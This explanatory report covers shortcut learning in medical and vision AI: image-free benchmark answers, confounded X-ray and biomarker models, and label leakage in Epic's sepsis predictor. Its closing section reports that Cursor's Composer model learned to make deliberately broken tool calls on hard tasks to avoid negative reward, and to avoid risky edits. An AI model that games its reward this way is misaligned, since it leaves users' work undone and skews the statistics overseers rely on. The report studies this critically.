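Benchmark makers know that some questions can be answered from the text alone, and a common way to find them is to tell a model that the image is missing and ask for its best guess. Asadi and colleagues compared this with removing the image without telling the model. GPT-5.1 scored lower on all three benchmarks when they told it to guess. Across the 30 subjects in MMMU-Pro, it scored higher in 23 when it wasn't told, higher in five when told to guess, and the same in two.

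The researchers infer that the model works in two ways, cautiously when it is openly guessing and otherwise by using hidden patterns in the benchmark. A simpler explanation may be enough, since the added instruction also asked for the reasons behind the answer, and a model told to guess may reason less thoroughly. Either way, a benchmark maker who uses the guessing instruction to find questions that don't need the image will miss some of them. The designers of MMMU-Pro had already removed questions that text-only models could solve, and all three models in the table still answered nearly half of the rest correctly without images.

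The team's own remedy, B-Clean, works in three steps:

1. Run every model in the comparison without the images.
2. Delete each question that at least one of them answered correctly.
3. Compare the models, with images, on the remaining questions.

This removed 77% of MicroVQA, 74% of MedXpertQA-MM and 75% of MMMU-Pro. GPT-5.1's eight-point lead over Gemini 2.5 Pro on MMMU-Pro disappeared.

B-Clean deletes questions that models answered correctly by luck, along with questions that have clues in the text. Even if the text contained no clues, and three models guessed independently among five options, at least one would be right on 49% of the questions. The remaining questions are also unusually hard for a model that uses the text, because all the text-based answers to them were wrong. This probably explains why GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% on the cleaned microscopy questions, less than random guessing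 would give. Asadi and colleagues accept that scores on the cleaned set are only useful for ranking the models used in the cleaning.

### What a high score without the image leaves open

Suppose a question describes a heavy smoker who is coughing blood and asks what the X-ray shows. A model could answer "lung tumour" from the description alone or from the tumour visible in the X-ray. If it still gives that answer without the image, the description is sufficient, but this doesn't show which of the two the model used when it had both. To find out, a researcher has to make the two conflict, for example by pairing the description with a healthy person's X-ray and seeing whether the answer changes. The higher scores with images in the table show that models often do use images, and Asadi and colleagues don't claim that they never do.

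Mirage Probes, a method from June 2026, uses a model's internal activity to detect "mirage" answers. According to the summary in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026), an answer counts as a mirage if the model gives nearly the same response with and without the image. On two open models, simple linear probes detected these answers 57% to 75% of the time, and probes that used differences in activity detected them 71% to 98% of the time. The method's developers distinguish between models that answer from the wording alone and models that build up false visual content internally and answer as if it were real. Cleaning a benchmark's text would help only with the first kind.

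They also argue that the wording of the questions can't explain what the probes pick up. However, a basic text classifier with no access to the models scored between 45% and 82%, so in some settings the wording may explain a good deal. The definition of a mirage has the same gap as the removal test. If the X-ray merely confirms what the description suggests, a model that uses both will give the same response with or without the X-ray.

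*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (October 2026) tests ten base models with blank images, wrong images from the same field, and images from an unrelated field. A wrong image is a better test than a missing one because it can contradict the text. *Beyond the Evidence Boundary* (2026) studies mirages in medical models as image quality gradually declines. The newest models in Asadi's tests were GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. These are no longer the most capable models, and later ones may produce mirages more or less often.

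### Beer, beans and knee X-rays

An auditor can sometimes remove any legitimate basis for a correct answer by training a model to predict something that the images shouldn't reveal. In 2024 Brandon Hill, Frances Koback and Peter Schilling of Dartmouth Health did this with more than 25,000 knee X-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a large American study of joint disease. They trained a ResNet-18 to predict whether a patient avoided beer or refried beans. Health Imaging's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability* reports an AUROC of 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans.

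The likely explanation involves several confounders. Koback, Hill and colleagues had earlier trained the same type of network to recognise which clinical centre took an X-ray, with over 95% accuracy (*Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis*, 2024). The centres differed in their patients' demographics and outcomes. A centre's images contain traces of their origin, such as the position of labels or the make of the machine, and its patients come from one region and share that region's eating habits. A network can therefore link the traces to diet without using any information about the knee.

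Networks could also predict a patient's sex and race from the X-rays, with accuracies of 98.7% and 92.1% according to ZME Science. (The same report describes the two AUROCs for beer and beans as accuracies, so these may be AUROCs too.) Sex alone could take a network a long way. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of the patients are women, and that 60% of the women and 30% of the men avoid beer. Women then make up 67% of those who avoid it and 36% of those who drink it. A model that detects only sex would have an AUROC of

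0.5 + (0.67 − 0.36)/2 = 0.65.

Part of the prediction may thus come from real anatomy, since men's and women's knees differ, though none of it comes from the beer.

The researchers tried to remove confounders such as the X-ray machine's manufacturer and the clinical site, with little success. Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer—they don't* quotes Hill as explaining that a network prevented from learning one such element will learn another that it had ignored. Networks could even predict the year an X-ray was taken. But the team cautions that a network that can learn a cue when trained on it doesn't necessarily use that cue in another task. The experiment therefore shows that something other than diet produced the scores, but not how much each confounder contributed.

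### Holding a second biomarker fixed

Everyone knows in advance that a good score for predicting beer or beans must be spurious. Good scores for predicting cancer biomarkers are harder to judge because a tumour's appearance may really contain the answer. A biomarker here is a molecular feature, such as a mutation in a particular gene, that helps doctors choose a treatment. Laboratories measure it with a molecular test, but many researchers train models to predict it from microscope images of stained tissue. *Confounding factors and biases abound when predicting molecular biomarkers from histological images* (Dawood et al., 2026) checked such models on 8,221 patients with breast, colorectal, lung or endometrial cancer.

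Biomarkers often occur together. Colorectal tumours with high microsatellite instability (MSI), a sign of faulty DNA repair, frequently also have a mutation in the BRAF gene. A model meant to detect the BRAF mutation could score well by detecting MSI instead.

| | BRAF mutation | No BRAF mutation |
|---|---|---|
| High MSI | 60 | 90 |
| No high MSI | 40 | 810 |

A model that detects only MSI flags 60% of the tumours with the BRAF mutation and 10% of those without it, which gives an AUROC of 0.75. Stratifying means splitting the patients by the second biomarker, here MSI, and scoring the model separately in each group. The model gives one output for all 150 tumours with high MSI and another for the other 850, so its AUROC is 0.5 within each group. A model that detected the effects of the BRAF mutation itself would have an AUROC above 0.5 in both groups.

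In their published replies to reviewers, Dawood and colleagues report substantial drops both when they split BRAF predictions by MSI and when they split MSI predictions by BRAF. Confusing the two could harm patients, since high MSI predicts a good response to certain immunotherapies, while patients whose tumours have the most common BRAF mutation need drugs that block BRAF.

The replies give exact figures for another case, predicting mutations of the TP53 gene in endometrial cancer. The team held fixed the tumour's grade, a pathologist's rating of how abnormal the tissue looks. They trained the models on TCGA, an American collection of tumours, and tested them on held-out TCGA patients and on a second collection, CPTAC.

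| Model | Patients | AUROC, all grades | AUROC, high grade only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts one biomarker | TCGA | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| Predicts several at once | TCGA | 0.86 | 0.77 |
| Predicts one biomarker | CPTAC | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| Predicts several at once | CPTAC | 0.74 | 0.60 |

Another TP53 model scored 0.70 on high-grade tumours in TCGA and 0.36 on those in CPTAC, so in CPTAC it ranked patients in the wrong order more than half the time. The researchers attribute this to the link between TP53 mutations and grade, which is strong in TCGA and weaker in CPTAC.

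Grade is a useful baseline because pathologists already record it. The University of Warwick's *AI cancer tools risk “shortcut learning” rather than detecting true biology* reports that the models scored just over 80% on some prediction tasks, while grade alone gave around 75%. On those tasks, a hospital using such a model would gain about five percentage points over grade alone.

A model's score can drop within a grade even if the model doesn't use a shortcut. If a TP53 mutation makes the tissue look more abnormal, a high grade is partly an effect of the mutation, so holding grade fixed removes some of the real evidence along with the spurious evidence. Splitting by a second mutation avoids this problem as long as neither mutation causes the other. The within-grade score is still the right one for deciding whether a model adds anything to a pathologist's rating.

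The three reviewers, whose reports the journal published, disagreed about the paper's value. One suspected that the drops might occur only with the modelling methods used. In response, Dawood's team added models built on TITAN, a large network that other researchers had trained on about 330,000 slides, and found the same pattern. They also added the models that predict several biomarkers at once. These could in principle have learned to separate the biomarkers, but their scores dropped too.

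Another reviewer objected that differences between patient populations might explain the results better than biology. The team repeated the analysis on 717 white breast cancer patients only, and the score for predicting the oestrogen receptor still fell from 0.85 overall to 0.66 among the lowest-grade tumours. Race is therefore an unlikely explanation, but other differences between hospitals remain possible ones. The same reviewer wanted the team to build a better model as well as diagnose the existing ones, and the team declined. The third reviewer called the paper excellent and was the only one whose assessment of the revised version reached the editors before they accepted it.

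A more practical objection was that doctors have no reason to accept a 90% accurate prediction when a standard laboratory test gives the answer directly. Dawood and colleagues agree that the models shouldn't replace such tests. They think the models could help doctors decide whom to test first, and could be used in research when too little tissue remains for a laboratory test.

### COVID-19 images from two sources

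Researchers had run into an extreme form of the same problem early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when several groups reported models that detected the disease in chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee rebuilt such models and found that most of their performance came from shortcuts (*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, 2020; final version 2021).

The training data made this almost unavoidable. The 408 positive images came from journal figures and websites, and the 112,120 negative ones came from ChestX-ray14, a collection from a single American hospital. Any difference between the sources, such as the style of lettering, matched the diagnosis perfectly. The researchers could not compare positive and negative images from the same source, because neither source contained both. The models lost about half of their performance when the researchers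 tested them on images from Spanish hospitals.

Attribution maps suggested that the models used the small letters that mark the left or right side of the body, so the team tested this by swapping the letters between one positive and one negative image. The predicted odds of COVID-19 rose about a millionfold for the negative image and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive one. Swapping 1,000 random patches of the same size had much smaller effects in nearly every case. Moving the shoulders in a negative image to the top corners, where they tend to be in positive images, multiplied the odds by about 700. Each figure comes from only one or two images, so these results show that the cues can matter a great deal but don't give an average effect.

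DeGrave and colleagues also looked for other reasons why the models did worse in Spain. Simpler networks did no better, and the gap persisted when the researchers counted Spanish patients as positive only if a radiologist saw signs of COVID-19 on their X-rays. Collecting positive and negative images from the same region did not solve the problem either. Models trained on the Spanish data, where the two kinds still came from different collections, did worse on the American and online images.

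A good score at a new hospital wouldn't have ruled out shortcuts. The researchers point out that networks can recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam equally well at other hospitals. If one sex has more COVID-19 everywhere, or staff everywhere scan the sickest patients from the front, a model that relies on these cues will pass an external test. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* later searched several COVID-19 datasets for specific cues that a model could exploit. It found differences in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, an early public dataset assembled by computer scientists, but no such differences in three datasets that medical professionals had curated.

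### Editing a finding into an X-ray

An auditor can cut and paste cues such as letters by hand, but a disease is harder to move from one X-ray to another. *RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2026) uses an image generator to add a disease to a real X-ray while leaving the rest of the patient's anatomy largely the same. The generator takes a healthy person's X-ray and a short text such as "right upper lobe mass". If adding a lung mass also raises a model's prediction of hernia, the model is probably treating one kind of illness as a sign of others.

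The test's reliability depends on the quality of the edits. Two radiologists examined 800 edited images and judged 93% of them realistic. For the six findings the team kept in the study, the requested finding was present in 89% to 99% of cases. An enlarged heart also appeared in 35% to 50% of the images for most other findings, and in 92% of those with added fluid in the lungs (oedema), so a model that predicts an enlarged heart in such an image may be correct.

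Cooke and colleagues tested four publicly available models by ranking each prediction among all the predictions for that finding. In ElixrB, a large model trained on X-rays and reports, adding unrelated findings raised the predictions of pneumonia and oedema by 58 to 75 percentile points. The least affected model, Ark+, still raised its predictions of every other finding by 20 to 58 points when the edit added a lung mass. The radiologists saw few unrelated diseases in the edited images, so an enlarged heart introduced along with the intended finding can't explain all of these increases. The researchers acknowledge that the edits may also leave traces that people can't see but models respond to.

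The team also trained a network on real X-rays from ChestX-ray14 together with edited versions in which the added finding appears without what usually accompanies it. The table compares this network's AUROC with that of an existing model trained only on real ChestX-ray14 images.

| Finding | ChestX-ray14, real only | ChestX-ray14, with edits | PadChest, real only | PadChest, with edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
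| Enlarged heart | 0.907 | 0.950 | 0.890 | 0.907 |
| Oedema | 0.766 | 0.901 | 0.762 | 0.796 |
| Fluid around the lungs | 0.862 | 0.909 | 0.832 | 0.847 |
| Pneumonia | 0.678 | 0.746 | 0.664 | 0.675 |
| Hernia | 0.820 | 0.922 | 0.784 | 0.898 |
| Mass | 0.810 | 0.854 | 0.841 | 0.833 |

The gains were mostly smaller at the Spanish hospital, which neither network had trained on, and models trained on far more data still did better there on most findings. The new network also learned a new shortcut. Each edit had added exactly one finding, so the network tended to underrate a second finding when one was already present. A patient with two diseases could therefore be diagnosed less accurately than before. Edits that add several findings at once might prevent this.

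### Research models and clinical products

None of the specialised medical models in these audits was a product in clinical use. The teams behind the masking, knee and COVID-19 studies trained their own networks, Dawood's team used open-source research methods, and Cooke's team tested public research models. The chatbots in Asadi's tests are commercial products that people ask about their health, but they are general-purpose models. The audits therefore don't give an error rate for any system that hospitals rely on. Few COVID-19 models reached clinical use. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* reports that a systematic review one year into the pandemic found a lack of clinically viable imaging models, and it gives shortcut learning as a major reason.

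## The Epic Sepsis Model: a deployed predictor and the cues it used

Epic Systems, an American company, sells hospitals electronic medical records software that includes a model to warn staff when a patient may be developing sepsis. Unlike the specialised research models in the X-ray and tissue audits, this model has been part of patient care for years, and outside researchers have tested it at many hospitals.

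Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to an infection, in which the patient's organs begin to fail. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports that sepsis causes an estimated 1.7 million adult hospital stays a year in the United States and contributes to about a third of hospital deaths. Antibiotics and intravenous fluids work best when they start early, but the first signs, such as a fever or a fast pulse, have many other causes. An accurate warning before doctors suspect sepsis would therefore be valuable.

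### The formula and who could see it

The first version of the model was a logistic regression, like the two-input model of shortcut learning, but with about 50 inputs. Epic's Emily Barey told Siwicki in *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research on its sepsis early warning model* that these included laboratory results, vital signs, medication orders and past hospital visits. Every 15 to 20 minutes, the model gave each patient a score from 0 to 100, and the software alerted staff if the score reached a threshold, which Epic recommended setting between 5 and 8. The system was locked and used the same weights at every hospital.

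Fierce Healthcare reported in *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* that 170 of Epic's customers, representing hundreds of hospitals, were using the model by 2021. Researchers complained that Epic's evidence for the model's accuracy was in confidential documents that no independent expert had reviewed. Epic replied that its customers' administrators could see the full formula and the list of inputs. A hospital could therefore look up the weight on a medication order, although outsiders could not. But the three health systems that supplied the training data were anonymous, so a hospital could not easily compare their patients and habits with its own.

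The formula also doesn't show how often a medication order is already in the record when the alert goes off, which is the most important question. The order's weight shows only how much it raises the score. The answer depends on when doctors at a particular hospital place their orders, so finding it requires checking the model's scores against dated patient records.

### The first independent test

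A team at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's hospital system, published such a check in 2021. It covered 27,697 patients and 38,455 hospital stays, 2,552 of them with sepsis. The model's AUROC was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83 in its documents. At a threshold of 6, the model flagged 18% of all stays but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67%). Only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis, so staff would have had to check about eight patients to find one case.

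Even the correct alerts often came too late to help. The model flagged 843 patients with sepsis, but doctors had already given all but 183 of them timely antibiotics. The model flagged 6,971 stays in all, or about 38 for each patient whose treatment an alert might have sped up.

Epic replied that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suited to a team that wants to check many patients, and hadn't tuned the model as a hospital should before using it. Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that the company also pointed out that the alert would probably have identified those 183 patients, whom doctors might otherwise have missed. The objection about the threshold is fair for the number of false alarms, but it doesn't explain the low AUROC, which doesn't depend on any threshold.

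Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, traced the gap to how Epic defined sepsis during training. Malcom reports in *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated onset to the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory work. Singh objected that this trained the model to predict sepsis that clinicians had recognised, at the time they recognised it.

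### How a doctor's order becomes an input

A doctor who suspects sepsis orders tests and antibiotics, and the orders go into the patient's electronic record. If the model uses those orders, its score can rise because the doctor already suspects sepsis. Researchers call this label leakage, which means that the inputs include information that reveals the outcome but would not be available when a prediction would be useful.

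A small example shows how well a model could score this way. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 of 1,000 patients develop sepsis, and that doctors order antibiotics for 40 of those 50 and for 60 of the others. A model that does nothing but detect the order flags 80% of the patients with sepsis and 6.3% of the rest. Its AUROC is

0.5 + (0.80 − 0.063)/2 = 0.87.

Before any doctor has placed an order, the model gives every patient the same score, so its AUROC is 0.5. It can only identify cases of sepsis that some doctor in the hospital already suspects.

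The scanner rule in the first example failed when it moved to a new hospital, but a rule based on antibiotic orders could keep scoring well at any hospital where doctors are good at recognising sepsis. The cue is accurate but comes late, so a test at a second hospital would not reveal the problem unless the testers also accounted for timing.

### Moving the cut-off earlier

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested the model on 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine between 2018 and 2020, of which 3,766 (4.9%) involved sepsis. The model had already produced its scores during normal care, so the researchers could choose a cut-off time and use each patient's highest score up to that point.

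A hypothetical patient scores 2, 3 and 4 before a doctor orders a blood culture, a test for bacteria in the blood. The scores rise to 13 and 20 after the order, and to 45 once the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis. The patient's highest score is 45 over the whole stay, 20 before the criteria are met, and 4 before the blood culture is ordered. A score of 20 would still trigger an alert, but a score of 4 would not.

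The team looked for four signs that clinicians had suspected sepsis: orders for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture, and a test for lactate, which often builds up in the blood during sepsis.

| Scores counted | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Whole stay, until discharge | 0.87 |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 |
| Before an order for fluids | 0.61 |
| Before the first order for antibiotics or fluids | 0.55 |
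| Before an order for a blood culture | 0.53 |
| Before the first order for a blood culture or lactate test | 0.49 |
| Before the first of all four orders | 0.47 |

The figures of 0.53 and 0.47, which appear in different accounts of the study, are therefore both correct. The University of Michigan's announcement, *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors’ suspicions*, gives 87%, 62% and 53% and leaves out the lowest figure. The 87% is an AUROC, but news reports then described it as the share of high-risk patients that the model identified. At the hospital's threshold of 6, the model flagged 79% of sepsis cases over the whole stay, 38% before the criteria were met and 20% before any of the four orders.

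In that last case, only 5% of the alerts were right. Since 4.9% of all stays involved sepsis, staff who picked patients at random would have done about as well.

Earlier evaluations had set the cut-off at the time the patient met the formal criteria, which is a poor substitute for the time doctors first suspected sepsis. In 85% of the sepsis cases, doctors had placed at least one of the four orders before the patient met the criteria. American hospitals have a reason to act early, because the government judges them partly on how quickly they treat sepsis. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment times* describes a survey in which 153 clinicians read accounts of eight real cases. On average, they recommended starting antibiotics seven hours before the patient met Sepsis-3, a widely used set of criteria.

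### Doctors' suspicion or a harder task?

The falling figures are expected if the model relies on doctors' orders, but they would also fall if it ignored the orders, because patients early in sepsis are less obviously ill and their records contain less information. Patients with sepsis had a median of 22 laboratory and medication orders on record at the first sign of treatment, and 79 by the time they met the criteria.

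The drop from 0.87 to 0.62 is especially weak evidence that the model relied on orders, because the 0.87 figure includes scores from after patients had met the sepsis criteria. By then their organs were failing, and vital signs and laboratory results alone might have been enough to identify sepsis.

Kamran and colleagues tried to separate the two explanations for the later drop, from 0.62 to 0.47. In one analysis, they divided the sepsis cases into five groups by the number of orders on record when treatment began. In every group, the model's predictions from before treatment were less accurate than its predictions from before the patient met the sepsis criteria, so a shortage of data can't be the whole explanation. But the gap was smaller for patients with more data, which suggests that the shortage explains part of the drop.

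They also built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but none of the doctors' orders.

| Scores counted | Epic's model | Comparison model |
|---|---|---|
| Before the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Before any of the four orders | 0.47 | 0.51 |

The comparison model also got worse, by 0.09, although it didn't use doctors' orders. If this is how much harder the earlier task is, difficulty accounts for 0.09 of the 0.15 that Epic's model lost, and doctors' orders account for the other 0.06. This split is only rough, because nursing scores may also reflect a nurse's worry about a patient, and a model already close to 0.5 can't get much worse. Still, it suggests that more than half of the drop in Epic's model came from the difficulty of early prediction.

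The method also puts any model at a disadvantage. Patients with sepsis met the criteria after a median of five hours, so only a few of their scores counted. Patients without sepsis never met the criteria, so all their scores counted, over a median stay of 86 hours. A longer stay gives a patient more chances to get a high score. This is realistic, since hospital alerts work the same way, but a model can have an AUROC slightly below 0.5 without ranking patients with sepsis below those without it at any given moment.

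A more direct test would be to delete the antibiotic order from a patient's record and recalculate the score, much as DeGrave's team did when they swapped the letters on X-rays. Epic's customers could do this with simple arithmetic, because the model is a logistic regression and they have the formula. Moving the cut-off changes both the orders on record and the patient's condition, so the study provides much stronger evidence that the first version gave Michigan's doctors almost no early warning than it does about which inputs caused this.

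### Epic's reply and the effect on patients

Epic responded to the 2024 study by saying that other organisations had tested the same model in clinical use, with different workflows, and found that it helped patients. Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds* quotes a spokesperson who cited 44% lower odds of death from sepsis, and antibiotics given about 40 minutes sooner with no increase in their use.

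The 44% comes from a study that compared patients before and after a hospital introduced the alert. Dutta and colleagues consider the study prone to bias because its researchers identified sepsis from billing codes, and staff who pay more attention to sepsis may diagnose milder cases. Suppose 20 of 100 patients with sepsis die in one year. The next year has the same 100 cases and 20 deaths, but doctors also diagnose 50 patients with mild sepsis, all of whom survive. The odds of death fall from 20/80 to 20/130, or by 38%, although the number of deaths is the same.

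*Improving Timeliness of Antibiotic Administration*, by Tarabichi, Cheng and colleagues, reports better evidence from a randomised trial in the emergency department of MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland. Doctors and pharmacists could see the warning for one group of patients, while the other group received standard care. The group with the warning received antibiotics sooner and spent more days alive and out of hospital. MetroHealth ended the trial early and turned the warning on for everyone. Trials that stop early because of good results tend to overstate the benefit, but random assignment rules out the problem of a changing mix of diagnoses.

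Yasir Tarabichi, who led the trial, argued in an announcement by Case Western Reserve University that studies of the score in isolation don't reflect how hospitals would use it. His point is compatible with the Michigan results. An alert that goes off after a doctor has ordered a blood culture doesn't raise any new suspicion, but it may still save time by prompting a pharmacist to get the antibiotics ready. Whether the alert saves time depends on the hospital's workflow, and Kamran and colleagues cite another study in which the model did not lead to earlier antibiotics.

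### Differences between hospitals

The first version's accuracy also varied from place to place. Published AUROCs range from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026). Differences in method, such as the cut-off, explain only part of this range.

Researchers from Michigan, Oregon and Washington University compared nine hospitals in one network, using more than 800,000 patient encounters from January 2020 to June 2022. Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several illnesses and more patients with cancer. The researchers suggest that sepsis is harder to distinguish from other problems in very sick people. Reliance on orders could produce the same pattern, because doctors give such patients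 antibiotics for many other reasons, so an antibiotic order is weaker evidence of sepsis. The comparison can't separate these explanations, but it shows that one hospital's AUROC may not hold at another.

A locked model's behaviour can also shift within one hospital. When COVID-19 arrived, sepsis alerts jumped at 24 hospitals even though they had fewer patients (Piatek, *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals*).

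### What changed in the second version

Epic released a new version in 2022. It replaces the single formula with gradient-boosted trees, a long series of small decision trees in which each corrects the errors of those before it. Each hospital trains the model on its own records, and the new version uses the Sepsis-3 definition of sepsis instead of billing codes. By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals used this version, and more than 100 organisations still used the old one.

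The inputs changed too, but they still reflect clinicians' decisions. Corporate documents described in STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* show that the company reduced the model's reliance on antibiotic orders. According to Dutta and colleagues, the new version's inputs still include medication administration, procedures and laboratory values. The presence of a laboratory value can itself reveal a clinician's suspicion, since a lactate result exists only if somebody ordered the test.

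The definition of sepsis also depends on what doctors do. To count as a case under Sepsis-3, a patient must have had a culture, antibiotics and signs of organ failure. Patients whose sepsis nobody noticed or treated don't count as cases, in training or in testing.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the new version on 227,091 encounters at four health systems. The researchers, who included Singh and Tarabichi, repeated the timing test by moving the cut-off to the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture.

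| Health system | AUROC before Sepsis-3 criteria | AUROC before any of the orders | Median warning before the first order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 0.80 | 7.1 hours |
| Oregon Health & Science | 0.85 | 0.82 | 3.4 hours |
| Emory | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1.4 hours |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 0.90 | 3.2 hours |

The warning times cover only the cases the model caught, with the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases. The drops are small, so most of the new version's accuracy doesn't depend on these orders coming before its predictions.

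Only part of the difference between Michigan's 0.80 and the old version's 0.47 should be credited to the new model, because the two studies covered different patients. The earlier study included only patients admitted to hospital, while the new study also included people whom doctors saw in the emergency department and sent home, most of whom are easy to tell apart from patients with sepsis. In Dutta and colleagues' data, the AUROC for Sepsis-3 was 0.89 for all encounters but 0.75 for patients admitted through the emergency department. A fair comparison uses the same patients for both versions. In that comparison, the old version scored between 0.65 and 0.84 before patients met the Sepsis-3 criteria, and the new one did better at every site, both before the criteria and before the orders.

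Two other features of the four-system study could make the new version look better than it is. The new version's alerts were live, so an alert could have prompted a doctor to order the culture and antibiotics that then made the patient count as a sepsis case. Wong and colleagues found no rise in sepsis rates after the switch, which makes a large effect unlikely. They also had to exclude patients who met the criteria in their first hour without a completed blood count, because Epic considers the model's scores unreliable at that stage. At Michigan this removed 30% of the sepsis cases.

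Dutta and colleagues avoided the first problem by running the model at Mass General Brigham, a group of hospitals in the northeastern United States, without showing clinicians the results. It scored 198,494 encounters in 2024. They conclude that using only scores from before treatment did not significantly reduce accuracy. For Sepsis-3, however, the test could hardly have detected a loss from excluding scores made after antibiotics or cultures. They had defined the onset of sepsis as the first culture or antibiotic, so the main analysis already excluded nearly everything that came later.

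The lactate test is more informative because it isn't part of that definition of onset. Counting only scores from before the first lactate order lowered the AUROC from 0.89 to 0.75, which is still far above chance but about as large a drop as the old version's at Michigan. Another measure, which depends on how common sepsis is among the patients tested, rose from 0.24 to 0.38. This suggests that the restriction also changed which patients were compared, which could explain some of the drop. At the four health systems, a cut-off at the lactate order lowered the AUROC by no more than 0.02. The new version therefore seems to rely less on doctors' suspicion than the old one, but the two studies' results differ on how much it still does.

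False alarms are still common. With a threshold that caught 82% of sepsis cases, the model flagged 21% of all encounters at Mass General Brigham, and about one in nine flagged patients had it. The median lead time was 3.4 hours. No threshold made more than half of the alerts correct.

### Deaths after one hospital system turned the alert on

A sepsis model can make accurate, early predictions without reducing deaths. *Real-world impact of a sepsis early detection model integrated into clinical workflow* (2026) examines whether fewer patients died with Epic's Early Detection of Sepsis Model, a name that covers both versions. The study compares 86,884 encounters in one health system before August 2024, when the model became visible to clinicians, with 14,254 in the four months after. The researchers trained models on the earlier records to estimate what would have happened without the alert.

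| Outcome | Expected without the alert | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 1.82% | 1.21% |
| Prolonged stay | 7.95% | 5.56% |
| Antibiotic use | 47.04% | 43.52% |

The lower antibiotic use is reassuring, because an alert with many false alarms might have led doctors to give antibiotics to more people who didn't need them. But the fall in deaths is so large that it is hard to attribute to a sepsis alert. It equals a third of all expected deaths, and sepsis contributes to only about a third of hospital deaths nationally. If the share was similar in this health system, the alert would have had to prevent nearly every death involving sepsis.

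Other changes probably contributed. The earlier period included a full winter, while the later one ran from late August to 26 December, so the estimates depend on how well the models adjusted for such differences. Unlike the MetroHealth trial, this comparison had no group of patients treated without the alert during the same months.

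## Deployed models that keep learning from users

The first version of Epic's sepsis model used the same weights for years. By contrast, the company Cursor can release a retrained version of Composer, a language model that writes and edits software in the Cursor code editor, about every five hours. It trains the model with rewards based on users' reactions, as Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (2026). They work for Cursor, and nobody outside the company has published a check of their figures or of the two problems they report.

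### A new version every five hours

Most of Composer's reinforcement learning takes place in simulated coding sessions, according to the Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). A simulation can reproduce a user's computer quite well, but the user is much harder to imitate. Jackson and colleagues therefore added training on real sessions, in a repeating cycle:

1. The editor records how people respond to the current version, and Cursor's software converts billions of tokens (short pieces of text) from these sessions into rewards.
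2. The training program adjusts the model's weights to make well-rewarded behaviour more likely.
3. Engineers run the new version through a set of tests, including CursorBench, which consists of tasks from the company's own programming work.
4. If the scores show no significant drop, the new version goes to users.

The process is fast so that the training data stays close to what the current model would produce. Older data increases the risk of strengthening a behaviour beyond the point where it helps.

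Each version's parameters stay fixed until the next version replaces it, so Composer is, strictly speaking, a series of locked models. But there can be 24 versions in five days, so someone who uses the editor all week is in practice using an adaptive system.

To measure the benefit, Cursor ran an A/B test, which gives different users different versions and compares the results. These are the reported changes for Composer 1.5:

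| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| The model's edit stays in the user's code | +2.28% |
| The user sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Delay | −10.3% |

Cursor gives no margins of error or numbers of users, so it is hard to tell how reliable these modest gains are. The first measure, the share of edits that users keep, could also rise because the model avoids risky edits. Suppose that users keep 95% of easy edits and 50% of risky ones, and that 80 of 100 requests are easy. If the model attempts them all, users keep 86% of its edits. If it attempts only the easy ones, they keep 95%, but the model has done less work. Nothing indicates that Cursor's gain came about this way, though Composer did at one point learn to avoid risky edits.

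### Broken tool calls

Composer reads files and runs commands by writing tool calls, which are instructions in a fixed format that other software carries out. A call in the wrong format is invalid and fails. Cursor originally left examples with an invalid call out of the training data. Composer then began making invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, and so avoided the negative reward.

Discarding an example has the same effect on training as giving it a reward of zero. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a success earns +1 and a failure −1, and that the model solves 20% of a certain kind of request. A proper attempt then earns 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 on average, while a broken call is discarded and so counts as zero. As in the toy model of reward-seeking, the behaviour that earns more spreads, so broken calls become more common. On requests that the model solves 80% of the time, a proper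 attempt earns +0.6 on average, and broken calls become rarer. Broken calls therefore concentrate on difficult tasks, even though they never earn a positive reward, because training makes proper attempts at those tasks less likely.

The rule would also have inflated the average reward in the training statistics. Suppose the model solves 20 of 100 difficult requests and fails 80, for an average reward of −0.6. If it breaks its calls on 50 of the requests it would have failed, the remaining data contain 20 successes and 30 failures, and the average rises to −0.2 even though the model has solved no additional requests.

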